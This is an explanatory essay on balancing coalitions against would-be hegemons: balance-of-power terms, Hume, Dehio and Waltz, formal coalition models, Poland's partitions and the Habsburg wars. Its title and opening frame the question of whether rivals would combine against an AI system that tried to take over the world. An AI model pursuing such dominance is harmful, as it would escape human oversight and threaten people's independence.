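# Balancing coalitions against would-be hegemons, and whether anyone would combine against a leading AI

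## States without a common ruler, and the words used for how they align

In international relations, a balancing coalition is two or more great powers allying to stop another state from dominating them all. The best-known cases come from Europe between the sixteenth century and 1945. The Habsburg dynasty, Louis XIV of France, Napoleon and Hitler each seemed at some point to be close to dominating the continent, and each time several other powers, often with little else in common, ended up fighting on the same side. Political scientists and historians disagree about how regular this pattern was and why it happened.

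Rivals have often combined against the strongest state, and some people now cite this as one reason to doubt that a single AI system could ever take over the world. They expect much the same response to whoever pulled ahead in AI. How far the comparison holds depends on what happened in the European cases. Several of the terms used to describe those cases mean something different in ordinary speech, and scholars use at least one of them in two senses.

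### Systems, anarchy and great powers

A system of states is a group of states in close enough contact that each has to consider what the others might do. Europe formed one from around 1500, and the kingdoms of ancient China formed another until Qin conquered the rest in 221 BC. Any claim about whether states combine against the strongest one needs to specify the system, because the answer can differ between systems. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared coalitions over five centuries and found that states frequently combined against a would-be hegemon within Europe, but much less often in the global system of sea powers.

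Theorists call such systems anarchic, meaning that no authority above states can protect them. Anarchy in this sense does not imply disorder, since states under it still sign treaties, trade, exchange ambassadors and may go decades without a war. A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, and the police back the court's judgment, but a state whose neighbour breaks a treaty and invades has only its own soldiers and whatever allies it can find. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to scale back its military commitments, draws the usual conclusion that because no government can be sure of another's intentions, none can safely rely on its neighbours' goodwill, and each has to acquire the means to defend itself. This is called self-help.

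A great power is a state strong enough to affect the security of every other leading state in its system, though definitions vary. McCallion defines great powers as states in the top rank of military power, and names the United States, China and Russia as today's. He says the Middle East has several important regional powers but no great power, because none of them can send serious force far beyond the region. In 1833 the German historian Leopold von Ranke set a much higher bar, requiring a great power to be able to hold its own against all the others even if they united. Taken literally, Ranke's test would leave most systems without a great power, and a state that passed it would be close to what later writers call a hegemon.

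There is also no clean way to measure strength, so governments deciding whether a rival was becoming too strong had to work from rough estimates. One widely used index, from the academic Correlates of War project, combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Iron and steel production was probably a better measure of strength in 1900 than it is now. Power also weakens with distance, so a state that looks overwhelming to its neighbours may be only a remote worry to others. And a poor country that cares enough can outlast a rich one that does not. McCallion's example is Afghanistan, which wore down Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States in turn.

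### Hegemons, and states on the way to becoming one

A hegemon is a state so strong that the others in its system cannot resist it even together. If four states hold 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent of their system's military strength, the strongest is far from being a hegemon, because any two of the others outweigh it. A would-be hegemon is a state that seems to be nearing hegemony, and the others have to make that judgement while they still have enough combined strength to act on it.

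Fiammenghi's 2011 article *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* describes how a state's security, meaning its probability of survival, changes as its power grows relative to that of other states. At first security rises with power, because a stronger state can attract allies and deter enemies. Past a certain threshold, more power makes the state less safe, because allies desert it and opponents mobilise. If it manages to keep growing despite this, its security rises again, since no state or group of states can defeat it any longer and the rest have little choice but to come to terms. A would-be hegemon is a state on the falling part of this curve, and it becomes a hegemon when it reaches the final rise.

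Fiammenghi's curve is useful, but it is a hypothesis about an idealised case, and it has no units that would let a historian mark where the threshold lay for, say, France in 1810. Writers also use "hegemony" more loosely, to mean leadership that others mostly accept. This is one reason people can disagree about whether the United States has been a hegemon since the Cold War while largely agreeing about its army and economy.

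### A balance, and the act of balancing

The double meaning causes most trouble in the phrase "balance of power". McCallion points out that it can refer to any distribution of strength, however lopsided, or to a rough equilibrium. American politicians who want a "favourable balance of power" generally want an imbalance in their own country's favour. The equilibrium sense is the relevant one for the question of would-be hegemons. In that sense, a balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state dominates. It is an outcome for the whole system at a given moment, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

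Balancing refers to the steps a state takes to offset a stronger one, and it has two main forms. Internal balancing means arming, by turning more of the state's own wealth, people and technology into military force. External balancing means allying with other states, and McCallion also counts attempts to keep adversaries from allying with each other. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied mostly on their own arsenals because there was no other great power whose allegiance could have shifted the balance between them.

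Balancing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a balance of power. Suppose three kingdoms have strengths of 10, 6 and 3. The two smaller ones ally and fight the largest, 9 against 10, and lose. They balanced as hard as they could, but the largest still became a hegemon. Suppose instead that neither of the smaller kingdoms arms or looks for an ally, but the king of the largest dies and his two sons split the realm between them. The system now has states of strength 6, 5, 5 and 3, which is a balance of power because none of them dominates, even though no state did any balancing.

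Much of the scholarly dispute depends on whether "balancing" means what states do or the balance of power that results. Fiammenghi gives the example of five states in which B grows stronger, A builds up enough strength to match it, and C, D and E do nothing. Many scholars would take this as evidence against the idea that states balance, since three of the four states facing B chose not to. Others would reply that the mechanism worked, because B did not come to dominate. Most later writers start from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which, as Fiammenghi complains, leaves room for both readings. In one chapter, balances arise even if no state aims at them, and in another, competition pushes states into behaving alike.

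The two readings call for different evidence. Testing whether states usually balance means counting what governments did, one decision at a time, and many cases of inaction would be strong evidence against the claim. The claim that hegemons do not emerge is consistent with those same cases, as long as someone eventually stopped the leader, though that might be too late for a state in the leader's path.

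### Joining the stronger side, or leaving the fight to others

A state facing a stronger one doesn't have to resist it. It can side with the stronger or more threatening state, for safety or for a share of the gains, which is called bandwagoning. It can also leave other states to do the resisting, which is called buck-passing. Schweller opens his 1994 article *Bandwagoning for Profit* by asking whether states more often ally with the weaker or the stronger side in a conflict.

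An invented case shows how the terms differ. Arvia has 100,000 soldiers, its neighbour Belmar has 70,000 and a third country, Corin, has 50,000. Arvia is about to invade Belmar, and Corin's government has to decide what to do.

If Corin balances, it allies with Belmar, and their 120,000 soldiers face Arvia's 100,000. If it bandwagons, it joins Arvia, and their 150,000 face Belmar's 70,000. Corin might bandwagon out of fear, if its ministers think Arvia will spare a neighbour that has made itself useful, or out of greed, if Arvia has promised them Belmar's ports. The word "profit" in Schweller's title refers to the second kind of motive. If Corin passes the buck, it keeps its army at home while Belmar fights alone, 70,000 against 100,000, and hopes that Belmar holds.

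Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, give two motives for taking that risk. A government may want to avoid the burden of a war that another state might fight for it, or it may expect to gain relative power if its rivals weaken each other. Suppose Belmar does hold, and each side loses 40,000 men. Arvia is down to 60,000 soldiers and Belmar to 30,000, while Corin still has its 50,000 and has moved from last place to a close second without fighting. But suppose instead that Arvia wins in a month, loses 10,000 men and conscripts 40,000 of Belmar's. Corin's 50,000 now face 130,000, no one is left to ally with, and Arvia has become a hegemon in this three-state system. Christensen and Snyder describe the general danger that an aggressor can remove potential opponents one at a time while they wait for one another to act.

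Buck-passing needs at least three players. Where there are only two great powers, as Waltz argued about the Cold War, neither can leave the other to somebody else, because no smaller state is strong enough to take its place. With several great powers, the temptation is always there. According to *The Best Defense*, a review of his work in The National Interest, the American theorist John Mearsheimer holds that buck-passing is even more common than balancing. Neighbours of an aspiring hegemon will form a coalition if they must, but would rather have one of their number do most of the work of stopping it. On that view, coalitions normally form late. Christensen and Snyder use "chain-ganging" for the opposite mistake, in which states tie themselves so closely to a reckless ally that they have to follow it into war.

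Buck-passing and bandwagoning can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases Corin's army does not fight Arvia's. They differ in what Corin's government wants, since a buck-passer would like the strong state to fail and a bandwagoner has a stake in its success. In the early weeks of a crisis, ministers may not yet have agreed on which they want. If Corin stays neutral but sells Arvia grain and horses throughout the war, reasonable people could classify that either way.

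Governments also act in ways these words don't cover. Fiammenghi lists "hiding", "hedging", "tethering", "binding" and several more terms that other scholars have proposed, many of them because they were frustrated with a choice between balancing and bandwagoning. States that hide ignore a threat or declare themselves neutral and hope that it passes. Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, doubted that balancing was the most common response.

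### The four European bids

The following four cases come up constantly in the literature, usually on the assumption that the reader already knows them.

| Would-be hegemon | Period | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Habsburgs (Charles V, then his heirs in Spain and Austria) | 1519–1659 | France, the Dutch Republic, England, Sweden, the Ottoman Empire | Spain and Austria made peace on losing terms in 1648 and 1659; France became the leading power |
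| France under Louis XIV | 1667–1714 | The Dutch Republic, England (Great Britain from 1707), Austria | Compromise peace in 1713–14; France kept much of what it had conquered, and the French and Spanish crowns stayed separate |
| France under Napoleon | 1799–1815 | Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia | Napoleon lost his throne in 1814 and, after a brief return, again in 1815 |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Britain, France, the Soviet Union, the United States | Unconditional surrender; the victors occupied and divided Germany |

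The opening dates mark Charles V's election as Holy Roman Emperor, Louis XIV's first war of conquest, Napoleon's seizure of power and Hitler's appointment as chancellor. These dates are conventions, and others would be just as defensible, particularly for the Habsburgs, whose rulers may not have been aiming at hegemony.

McCallion's list also includes Imperial Germany, which fits less well than the others because historians still dispute whether it was seeking mastery before 1914. He concludes from his list that the pursuit of hegemony has historically been a losing proposition. That suits his argument that the United States should give up trying for global dominance, though the cases are standard ones. The list's omissions are a larger problem. All its cases are European and all ended in failure for the would-be hegemon, but the Qin conquered every one of their rivals.

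The column of opponents also makes the coalitions look more stable than they were. Russia, Austria and Prussia were each allied with France for part of the Napoleonic period, and the Soviet Union had a pact with Hitler until he invaded in 1941.

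## The argument that rival states will stop a would-be hegemon

The coalitions kept losing and regaining members, yet all four European bids failed. Many writers have concluded that this happened through a general mechanism, in which a state that comes close to dominating its neighbours gives them a common reason to oppose it, and together they are strong enough to stop it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume found the pattern in ancient Greece in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752). The German historian Ludwig Dehio traced it through four centuries of European wars in *The Precarious Balance* (first published in German, 1948). Kenneth Waltz turned it into a general theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). They agreed on the broad pattern but explained it differently.

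### Hume, Dehio and Waltz

Hume wrote that in ancient Greece every prevailing power "was sure to meet with a confederacy against it", often one made up of its former allies. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans crushed the Spartans at Leuctra in 371 BC, then sided with Sparta. Hume doubted that careful calculation explained all of this. Much of it looked to him like rivalry for honour, and he compared it to ostracism, the Athenian practice of voting to exile a citizen who had become too prominent. He thought either motive had the same effect.

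Hume admitted that Rome was an awkward case for the argument. Its neighbours let it subdue them one after another. When Hannibal of Carthage invaded Italy, Philip V of Macedon stayed neutral until Hannibal was winning and then allied with him. Rhodes and the Achaean League of Greek cities, both famous for their good sense, later helped Rome against Philip. Hume thought Hiero of Syracuse was the only ruler in Roman history who understood the danger. Although Hiero was Rome's ally, he sent help to Carthage during a revolt because he thought that if Carthage fell, nobody would be left to restrain Rome.

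Hume recommended preserving a balance of power as common sense, but he thought the rulers of his own day followed this maxim little more than the ancients had. *David Hume's Balancing Act* (Charette 2020) argues that both supporters and critics of Waltz's school have misread Hume as an early spokesman for a universal, scientific theory.

Dehio argued that the European coalitions kept winning because they could draw on resources from outside the contest. In a passage quoted in *Ludwig Dehio* (1988), an article in a European federalist journal, he wrote that "new weights" from the edges of Europe and the world beyond were always added to the coalition's side of the scales. The sea powers in the west, above all Britain, brought the wealth of overseas territories, and the great land powers in the east, later Russia in particular, brought the resources of Eurasia. Spain, France or Germany might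 outweigh its immediate neighbours, but not its neighbours and these reserves together. Dehio thought this pattern ended in 1945, when the powers on the edges had outgrown the states they had helped to save.

Waltz claimed much more than either of them. He argued that wherever states live in anarchy and want to survive, balances of power will tend to form, whether or not anyone intends them to. He compared this to a market, where firms that each want only a profit end up producing a common price. He also explained why politicians rush to back a winner and states do not. The defeated contenders for a party's presidential nomination support the winner because he doesn't threaten their safety and may offer them a job. A state that helps another to supremacy has nothing to protect it afterwards, so Waltz expected weaker states to join the weaker side if they were free to choose.

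### The argument, premise by premise

Their reasoning can be combined into a single argument with six premises.

1. No authority above states can protect them.
2. States want to stay independent.
3. A dominant state would threaten the independence of the others.
4. The others can see dominance coming while there is still time to act.
5. Together, the others are stronger than the leader.
6. They can combine in time, and stay combined until the leader gives up or loses.

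The argument assumes anarchy, meaning that no higher authority protects states from one another. Some critics think that law, trade and international institutions have made this a poor description of modern politics. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, granted that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed, but questioned whether they had changed enough. Defenders can reply that these restraints work best against weak states. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto any action against itself.

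Rulers often want other things more than independence. Hume complained that three kings allied to Rome, Massinissa, Attalus and Prusias, were "gratifying their private passions" and never suspected that they were helping Rome to subjugate them. Waltz would reply that competition punishes states that neglect their survival. But he also noted that states die far less often than firms do, so this pressure must work slowly. In a system of five or six great powers, a single power that values gaining a province over its long-term security can decide a war long before competition changes its behavior.

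**The threat from a dominant state.** A dominant state might be content with tribute or trading privileges and leave its neighbours' governments alone, so submitting could harm them less than fighting. Stephen Walt starts from a similar observation in his theory that states balance against threat rather than strength. The usual reply is that a mild ruler can change his mind or leave his army to a harsher successor, and by then nobody will be able to resist. Hume thought the leading Greek state made enemies "however moderate in the exercise of its authority". The risk of harsher rule later gives every government a reason to worry, though a small state beside a very large one might still sensibly prefer to submit.

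The argument assumes that states will recognise a bid for hegemony in time to stop it. While Rome and Carthage were still fighting, a Greek named Agelaus warned a congress of his countrymen that the winner would not stop at Italy and Sicily. Hume complained that no state had seemed alarmed, though he mentioned the speech in a footnote. Governments can also make the opposite mistake and see a bid where there is none. In an essay on Germany and the world wars, Dehio described Britain and Germany each fighting what it saw as the other's hegemony, though they meant different things by the word. Conquest on a continental scale usually takes years and is hard to hide, which supports the assumption. But the clearest evidence of a bid is a series of victories, and each victory also makes the leader harder to stop.

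By definition, a would-be hegemon is at first weaker than the other states combined, but this may not stay true for long. Conquests add to the leader's strength and subtract from the opposition's, and allied armies under separate commanders seldom fight as well as their combined numbers suggest. Dehio argued that Europe's coalitions could bring in fresh resources faster than the leader could conquer them. But his account also implies that the continental states might have lost without outside help, and a system that includes the whole world has no outside source of help.

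Most of the doubt about the argument concerns whether states will combine and stay combined, because each is tempted to pass the buck to the others. Hume worried about the opposite fault in Britain. He thought it was so eager to fight France that its allies counted on British forces as their own and refused reasonable peace terms. By his reckoning, the peace that Britain made in 1697 had been on offer since 1692. His complaint suggests another problem for a coalition, that one dependable member can make the rest less careful.

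The standard reply to the worry about buck-passing is that, as the danger grows, each state realises the coalition will fail without it. A small calculation shows that whether this is enough to make states join depends on how much they trust each other.

### When is it worth joining?

Suppose a leader has a strength of 50 and three other states have strengths of 25, 20 and 15. The stronger side always wins, and a state that doesn't join the coalition stays neutral. The three states can beat the leader only if they all join, because together they have 60 and any two have at most 45.

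Joining costs a state 3, whatever the outcome. Stopping the leader is worth 10 to each of the three, including any that stayed out. A state's decision to join changes the outcome only if both of the others join. Let *p* be the chance that they do. The expected gain from joining is then 10*p*, so joining is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.3. If the leader offers the state 2 to stay out, joining costs it 5 in total, and *p* has to be above 0.5.

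To estimate *p*, a government has to guess what its two potential allies will do. If it thinks each will join with probability *q*, independently of the other, then *p* is *q*². It should join if *q* is above about 0.55, or above about 0.71 if it has been offered the payment. For example, if *q* is 0.6, then *p* is 0.36, and the government should join only if it has not been offered the payment.

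If every state expects the others to join, each gains 7 by joining and either nothing or 2 by staying out, so all of them join. If every state expects the others to stay out, each would lose 3 by joining, so none does. Both outcomes are stable, although the states' strengths and interests are the same in both.

Doubt also reduces what the leader must offer a state to stay out of the coalition. A state that was certain its allies would join would want more than 7 to stay out, but one that was 60 per cent confident in each ally would accept anything above 0.6. The leader has to win over only one of the three states.

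A coalition with strength to spare is not necessarily safer. If the leader had only 40, the states with 25 and 20 could beat it alone. The state with 15 would never make the difference, so it would stay at home, which does no harm in this case. But if four states with 20 each faced a leader with 50, any three of them would be enough, and a state would make the difference only if exactly two of the other three joined. The chance of that is 3*q*²(1 − *q*), which can exceed 0.3 but is never higher than about 0.44. Because it never exceeds 0.5, a payment of 2 would keep any of the four at home, however much it trusted the others. The leader would have to pay two of them.

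This assumes that the four can't coordinate. If they met and agreed on which three would fight, each of those three would know it was needed, and the fourth would be safe without fighting. The example also leaves out the ways real coalitions reward members and punish states that stay out.

### Formal models of the same problem

In *The Balance of Power* (1989), the political scientists Niou, Ordeshook and Rose asked what far-sighted states would do. They called a system stable if no state in it faces the loss of its sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter, and requires that the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others. A system can therefore be stable even while states gain and lose provinces.

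*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) models leaders who want more resources but will not risk their country's survival to get them. In the model, a side with more than half of all resources can defeat the rest, so no state will help a partner gain more than half, because the partner could then turn on it.

Suppose three states have strengths of 40, 35 and 25. The two larger ones could divide the third between them and end up with 50 each. The third can prevent this by giving 10 to the largest and surviving with 15. The largest then has 50 without a fight and can gain nothing more unless the others let it become dominant. The threatened state can bargain because the largest could reach a majority with its help. In a system with strengths of 30, 30, 30 and 10, the small state has no such protection, because any two of the large states have a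 majority and it can never turn a losing side into a winning one.

Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) gives less support to Waltz. In Powell's model one state attacks another, and a third can wait, help the victim or join the attacker. Whoever wins then bargains over the gains. If the third state helps the weaker side, it is less likely to win, but it will be in a better bargaining position if it does, because its partner is less able to dictate terms. States in the model mostly wait or side with the stronger state, and relatively rarely balance.

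### Usually balancing, and hegemony never lasting

If all six premises usually hold, they support the claim that states usually balance. People often confuse this with the claim that no hegemony lasts, which could be true even if states never balanced.

Hume's separate argument for the second claim was that enormous monarchies decay from within. Nobles who live comfortably at court won't serve on remote frontiers, so the ruler has to hire foreign mercenaries, who have no attachment to him and sooner or later turn against him. Hume similarly thought the Habsburgs' scattered lands and reliance on mines were more likely to bring them down than to let them overcome the resistance around them. But he went too far in writing that the fall of such empires "never can be very distant from their establishment". Rome dominated the Mediterranean for about five centuries, and its decline came too late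 to help the Carthaginians.

Waltz expected a balance to form again after a disruption, but set no time limit. A hegemony of any length is compatible with that.

Neither claim means that a would-be hegemon will be deterred. Niou and colleagues, in *System stability and the balance of power*, quote a definition of the balance of power by Quincy Wright, an American scholar of war, in which every state is continuously convinced that aggression would meet "an invincible combination of the others". In Dehio's account of the great bids for supremacy, the bidders had no such conviction. Each was a newcomer with no predecessor's experience to draw on, and its early victories made it reckless. So the argument could be right about how these wars end, and a war like that of 1939–45 could still happen.

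### The partitions of Poland

Even where a balance holds, it may protect only the states that take part in it. In the eighteenth century the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest countries in Europe, but it had a small army, and a single deputy could block its parliament. By 1771 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire. Austria feared Russian rule on the lower Danube, and Frederick II of Prussia, Russia's ally, did not want to be drawn into a war between Austria and Russia.

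In 1772 the three powers settled the matter at Poland's expense, taking nearly a third of its territory. Russia gave up its ambitions on the Danube and took Polish land instead, while Austria and Prussia took shares so that Russia would not get ahead of them. Russia's share was the largest in area, and Austria's had the most people. Prussia's was the smallest, but it joined East Prussia to the rest of Frederick's kingdom.

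The Poles then tried to strengthen their state against outside pressure. They allied with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that abolished the deputies' veto. Russia invaded the next year. Prussia abandoned its ally and joined Russia in a second partition in 1793. An uprising led by Tadeusz Kościuszko failed in 1794, and in 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what remained of Poland.

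In the first partition of Poland, the three powers did much of what balancing is supposed to do, keeping one another from gaining too much and avoiding a war among themselves. Dehio wrote that Russia, as it expanded in this period, "broke piece after piece off the eastern edge of western Europe" while also helping to stop the continent's would-be hegemons. Poland did not become an independent state again until 1918.

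## What counts as a bid for hegemony, tested on the Habsburgs

Most lists of would-be hegemons begin with the Habsburgs, an Austrian dynasty that by 1520 also ruled Spain, the Netherlands and southern Italy. Nearly every other important ruler in Europe fought them at some point between 1519 and 1659, but it is not obvious that they were trying to dominate the continent. The historian Paul Kennedy called his chapter on this period "The Habsburg Bid for Mastery", but admitted in its section *The Meaning and Chronology of the Struggle* that the title might seem a little forced. Some Habsburg ministers talked of world monarchy, but Kennedy saw "no conscious plan to dominate Europe in the manner of Napoleon or Hitler".

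Whether the Habsburgs made a bid for hegemony depends on the evidence used: their share of resources, their rulers' aims or their rivals' fears. A large share of resources makes domination possible, but a ruler can inherit one without wanting to dominate anybody, and may not be able to use it all. Aims are closest to what people ordinarily mean by a bid, but rulers conceal them and may expand them after a victory. Rivals' fears affect whether a coalition forms, but rivals make mistakes and have reasons to exaggerate.

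### The charge of universal monarchy

The Habsburgs' enemies accused them of seeking "universal monarchy", which began as a legal idea. Roman law described the emperor as lord of the world, but kings in France and elsewhere obeyed no superior. Lesaffer, in *The Law of Nations in Renaissance Europe*, explains that medieval lawyers reconciled the two by holding that the kings were rightly independent in practice, while the emperor kept legal authority over Christendom as a whole. He had to defend Christendom against outside enemies and, if necessary, correct the church. An emperor could therefore claim universal monarchy without deposing any other king.

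Mercurino di Gattinara, grand chancellor to Charles V, wanted to put the idea into practice. When Charles became emperor-elect in 1519, Gattinara wrote to him that God had set him "on the way towards a world monarchy" (the letter appears in Vision's *Where the Sun Never Set*). He hoped Charles would use control of Italy to build a lasting peace among Christian princes under his guidance, followed by a crusade against the Ottoman Empire and a council to reform the church. Lesaffer thinks Charles never fully accepted this programme and cared more about his family's inheritance.

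The phrase later became an accusation of conquest and tyranny. In 1595 the English writer Francis Bacon charged Spain with turning France upside down, usurping Portugal, making war on the Low Countries and enslaving the Indians. These events were real, but they don't show that a single plan lay behind them. Pamphleteers debated universal monarchy throughout the Thirty Years War, and according to Forschungsstelle "Westfälischer Friede", a German research centre on the peace of 1648, the main warring rulers themselves aspired to the top position in Europe. An accusation from a rival ruler is therefore weak evidence of what the Habsburgs intended.

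### Charles V, 1519–1556

Charles inherited the Netherlands from his father. In 1516 he succeeded his grandfather Ferdinand in Spain, Naples, Sicily and Sardinia, and Spain's American conquests came with them. His other grandfather, the emperor Maximilian, died in January 1519 and left him the Austrian lands. That June the seven German princes who elected the emperor chose Charles over Francis I of France. They expected rewards for their votes, and the Fugger merchant family provided most of the money, as Mutschlechner recounts in *Charles V and the dream of a universal monarchy*.

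So Charles became the most powerful ruler in Christendom through marriages, deaths and bribery, before he had conquered anyone. France still had about twice as many people as Spain, in a much more compact kingdom, but Charles's lands now lay along most of France's land borders.

War began in 1521, with the pope and Henry VIII of England on Charles's side. In 1525 Charles's army captured Francis at Pavia in northern Italy. While a prisoner, Francis accepted the Treaty of Madrid, which obliged him to give up Burgundy and to supply troops, ships and money for Charles's expedition to Italy. Gattinara refused to seal the treaty. He preferred a stable alliance with the Italian states against France, while Charles wanted to recover land that he thought belonged to his family.

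Francis repudiated the treaty as soon as he was free. In May 1526 he formed the League of Cognac with the pope, Venice, Florence and Francesco Sforza of Milan, who owed his duchy to Charles's armies. Henry VIII moved towards the League and later declared war on Charles. As the theory predicts, several of Charles's recent partners turned against him once he had won.

But the coalition lost. Charles's unpaid soldiers sacked Rome in 1527, and the next year the Genoese admiral Andrea Doria took his fleet from the French side to Charles's. In 1529 the pope made peace at Barcelona and Francis at Cambrai, leaving Venice and Florence to make what terms they could. Charles dropped his demand for Burgundy and the Madrid treaty's description of him as head of the secular princes, but Francis accepted his control of Italy. Charles's imperial claims became more modest just as his position in Italy became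 secure.

Francis also turned to Suleiman, the Ottoman sultan, whose armies destroyed the Hungarian army at Mohács in 1526 and besieged Vienna in 1529. In 1543 French and Ottoman forces besieged Nice together, and the Ottoman fleet spent the winter in the French port of Toulon. The next year, at Crépy, Francis made peace with Charles and promised him troops against the Ottomans. A day later he offered the same help against Germany's Protestants, with whom he had been dealing. Henry VIII had invaded France that summer as Charles's ally, and Charles left him to fight alone.

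Peace with France let Charles deal with the Schmalkaldic League, an alliance of German Protestant princes and towns. In June 1546 he told his sister that he would attack its leaders on the pretext that they had broken the peace against the Duke of Brunswick. He said this would not fool people for long but would divide his opponents. Nexon (2009), in *The Struggle for Power in Early Modern Europe*, points out that political scientists usually expect the reverse, a ruler presenting a power struggle as a religious one. The pretext did divide them. Maurice of Saxony, a Protestant, fought for Charles against his own cousin and received the cousin's title as elector. The pope also sent troops, but recalled them before the decisive battle, which Charles won in April 1547.

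In 1548 Charles imposed a religious compromise, the Augsburg Interim, which Protestants resented. Maurice also resented Charles personally for holding his father-in-law prisoner. Maurice changed sides and allied with Henry II of France, who took the border cities of Metz, Toul and Verdun. Most Catholic princes stayed neutral, and in 1552 Maurice's army nearly caught Charles at Innsbruck. Charles's brother Ferdinand negotiated with the rebels, and the Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory.

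Charles then gave up his titles, beginning with a ceremony in Brussels in October 1555. His son Philip II received Spain, the Netherlands, the Italian lands and the Americas. Ferdinand kept Austria and became emperor, and his descendants kept the title. The largest concentration of power in Europe had split in two, partly because the family couldn't agree on a single heir.

### Philip II and the Dutch Revolt

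Philip forced France to make peace in 1559, and the Ottomans agreed to a series of truces from 1578. His worst trouble came from his own subjects in the Netherlands, who resented new taxes, the persecution of Protestants and his officials' disregard for provincial privileges. Fighting began in 1568, and in 1572 rebels seized much of Holland and Zeeland.

In 1576 unpaid Spanish soldiers sacked Antwerp, and Catholic and Protestant provinces joined forces to expel them. Even a Habsburg, Philip's nephew Matthias, came from Austria to be the rebels' nominal governor. But Calvinist militancy in the towns alarmed Catholics in the south, and in 1579 several southern provinces returned to Philip. The next year he took Portugal, using an army to enforce a good hereditary claim.

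Until 1585, Elizabeth I of England mostly helped the rebels with money and volunteers. That year, with Antwerp about to fall to Spain, she sent about 7,000 soldiers, and three years later Philip sent the Armada against her. France was fighting its own religious wars, in which Philip paid a party of Catholic nobles. The French king, Henry IV, declared war on Spain in 1595, and France, England and the Dutch formed an alliance in 1596. Henry made a separate peace in 1598, and England made peace in 1604. The Dutch signed a twelve-year truce in 1609, still in control of the northern provinces.

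Philip's aims are hard to classify. In lectures summarised on Daily Kos, a political blog, the historian Geoffrey Parker noted that Philip used the motto *Non Sufficit Orbis*, "the world is not enough", and treated God's service and his own as the same thing. But a review of Parker's work in The Spectator (1998) describes a king and advisers who were afraid of losing what they had, and who thought that if Spain lost the Netherlands it would lose its Italian possessions too. A ruler who believes this will fight as hard as he can for every province, and his neighbours may be unable to tell this from a plan of conquest.

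### The Thirty Years War, and the end of the war with Spain

In 1618 Bohemian Protestants rebelled against Ferdinand of Austria, who became Emperor Ferdinand II the next year. They gave the Bohemian crown to Frederick V of the Palatinate. The Spanish and Austrian Habsburgs had recently agreed to work together, and Spain sent money and troops. Bavaria led an army of Catholic princes for Ferdinand, and the Lutheran elector of Saxony also joined him in return for territory. Frederick's father-in-law, James I of England, gave him little help, and the Bohemians lost outside Prague in 1620.

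Denmark entered the war in 1625 with promises of English and Dutch money. The old Catholic Encyclopedia on New Advent says that its king, Christian IV, had long wanted control of Protestant dioceses in northern Germany and of the mouth of the Elbe, so fear of the emperor was not his only motive. The following year France made peace with Spain, and it soon besieged its own Protestants at La Rochelle. Christian lost badly and withdrew in 1629.

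By then imperial troops had reached the Baltic, and Ferdinand had ordered Protestants to return church lands taken since 1552. In 1630 the electors, led by Catholic Bavaria, made him dismiss Wallenstein, the general who had won him the north.

That July King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden landed in Germany. The manifesto printed to justify the invasion, available in Themenportal Europäische Geschichte's *Das schwedische Kriegsmanifest vom Juli 1630* (2005), begins with an old proverb that nobody can have peace for longer than his neighbour likes. According to Norrhem's *Mercenary Swedes*, France paid Sweden about 400,000 riksdaler a year from 1631 under a five-year agreement, and in some years of the long relationship that followed, French money made up a fifth of the Swedish budget. This was a form of buck-passing, since France wanted the Habsburgs weakened and paid Sweden to do most of the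 fighting.

It worked for about three years. Saxony, which had fought for the emperor in 1620, joined Sweden in 1631 after his army invaded it. Gustavus died in battle in 1632, the Swedes lost heavily at Nördlingen in 1634, and Saxony returned to the emperor's side in 1635. France itself then declared war on Spain.

In 1640 Catalonia and Portugal rebelled against Spain, and the Catalans accepted the French king as their ruler. Sweden attacked Denmark in 1643, and the emperor sent an army to help the Danes, who had been fighting him eighteen years earlier. In January 1648 the Dutch made a separate peace with Spain, though they had promised France not to. The emperor settled with France and Sweden at Westphalia later that year. Spain, short of money after decades of war on several fronts, kept fighting France, which was distracted by a revolt at home. England joined France in 1657, and in the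 Peace of the Pyrenees two years later Spain ceded Roussillon and most of Artois.

### Was it a bid?

Charles V is the best candidate by resources alone, but he could not pool them because each territory had its own assemblies and its own limits on what a ruler could demand. Whether he aimed at hegemony is doubtful. *Charles V and the vision of universal monarchy* reproduces his abdication speech, in which he insisted that he had sought the imperial crown "not in order to rule over a multitude of kingdoms". A retiring emperor would naturally say that, but most of his conduct also fits a man defending an inheritance. His rivals sincerely feared him, but their fears don't settle whether the danger was real.

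The Habsburgs' behavior when they were winning may be a more useful test. After Pavia, Charles demanded Burgundy and French help in Italy. After his German victory he tried to settle the religion of the Empire, and in 1629 Ferdinand II tried to reverse decades of changes in church property. In each case a ruler without a master plan used a temporary advantage to dictate terms to people who could previously refuse him. That seems enough to call these episodes bids, even if the 140 years as a whole were not one. None of them brought the Habsburgs close to being able to defeat all their rivals combined.

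### Coalition or revolt

The timing of the opposition supports the balancing reading. The League of Cognac followed Charles's victory at Pavia, the French alliance with the German princes followed his victory of 1547, and Sweden invaded after the imperial advance to the Baltic. Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, says the Habsburg gains in the years before that invasion spurred their many enemies to greater efforts. Catholic France helped Muslims, Lutherans and Calvinists against a Catholic dynasty, which is hard to explain except by fear of Habsburg power or hope of gain at Habsburg expense.

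Nexon accepts that balancing and overextension both played a part, but he thinks accounts built on them leave out the effects of religious division inside the Habsburg lands. Those lands were a composite monarchy, a collection of territories under one ruler, each with its own laws, privileges and bargain with him. This helped the ruler because people in Castile and Holland had different grievances and little reason or ability to rebel together. He could also play nobles off against towns. Normally only a famine, a disputed succession or demands that offended everyone at once would produce a general revolt.

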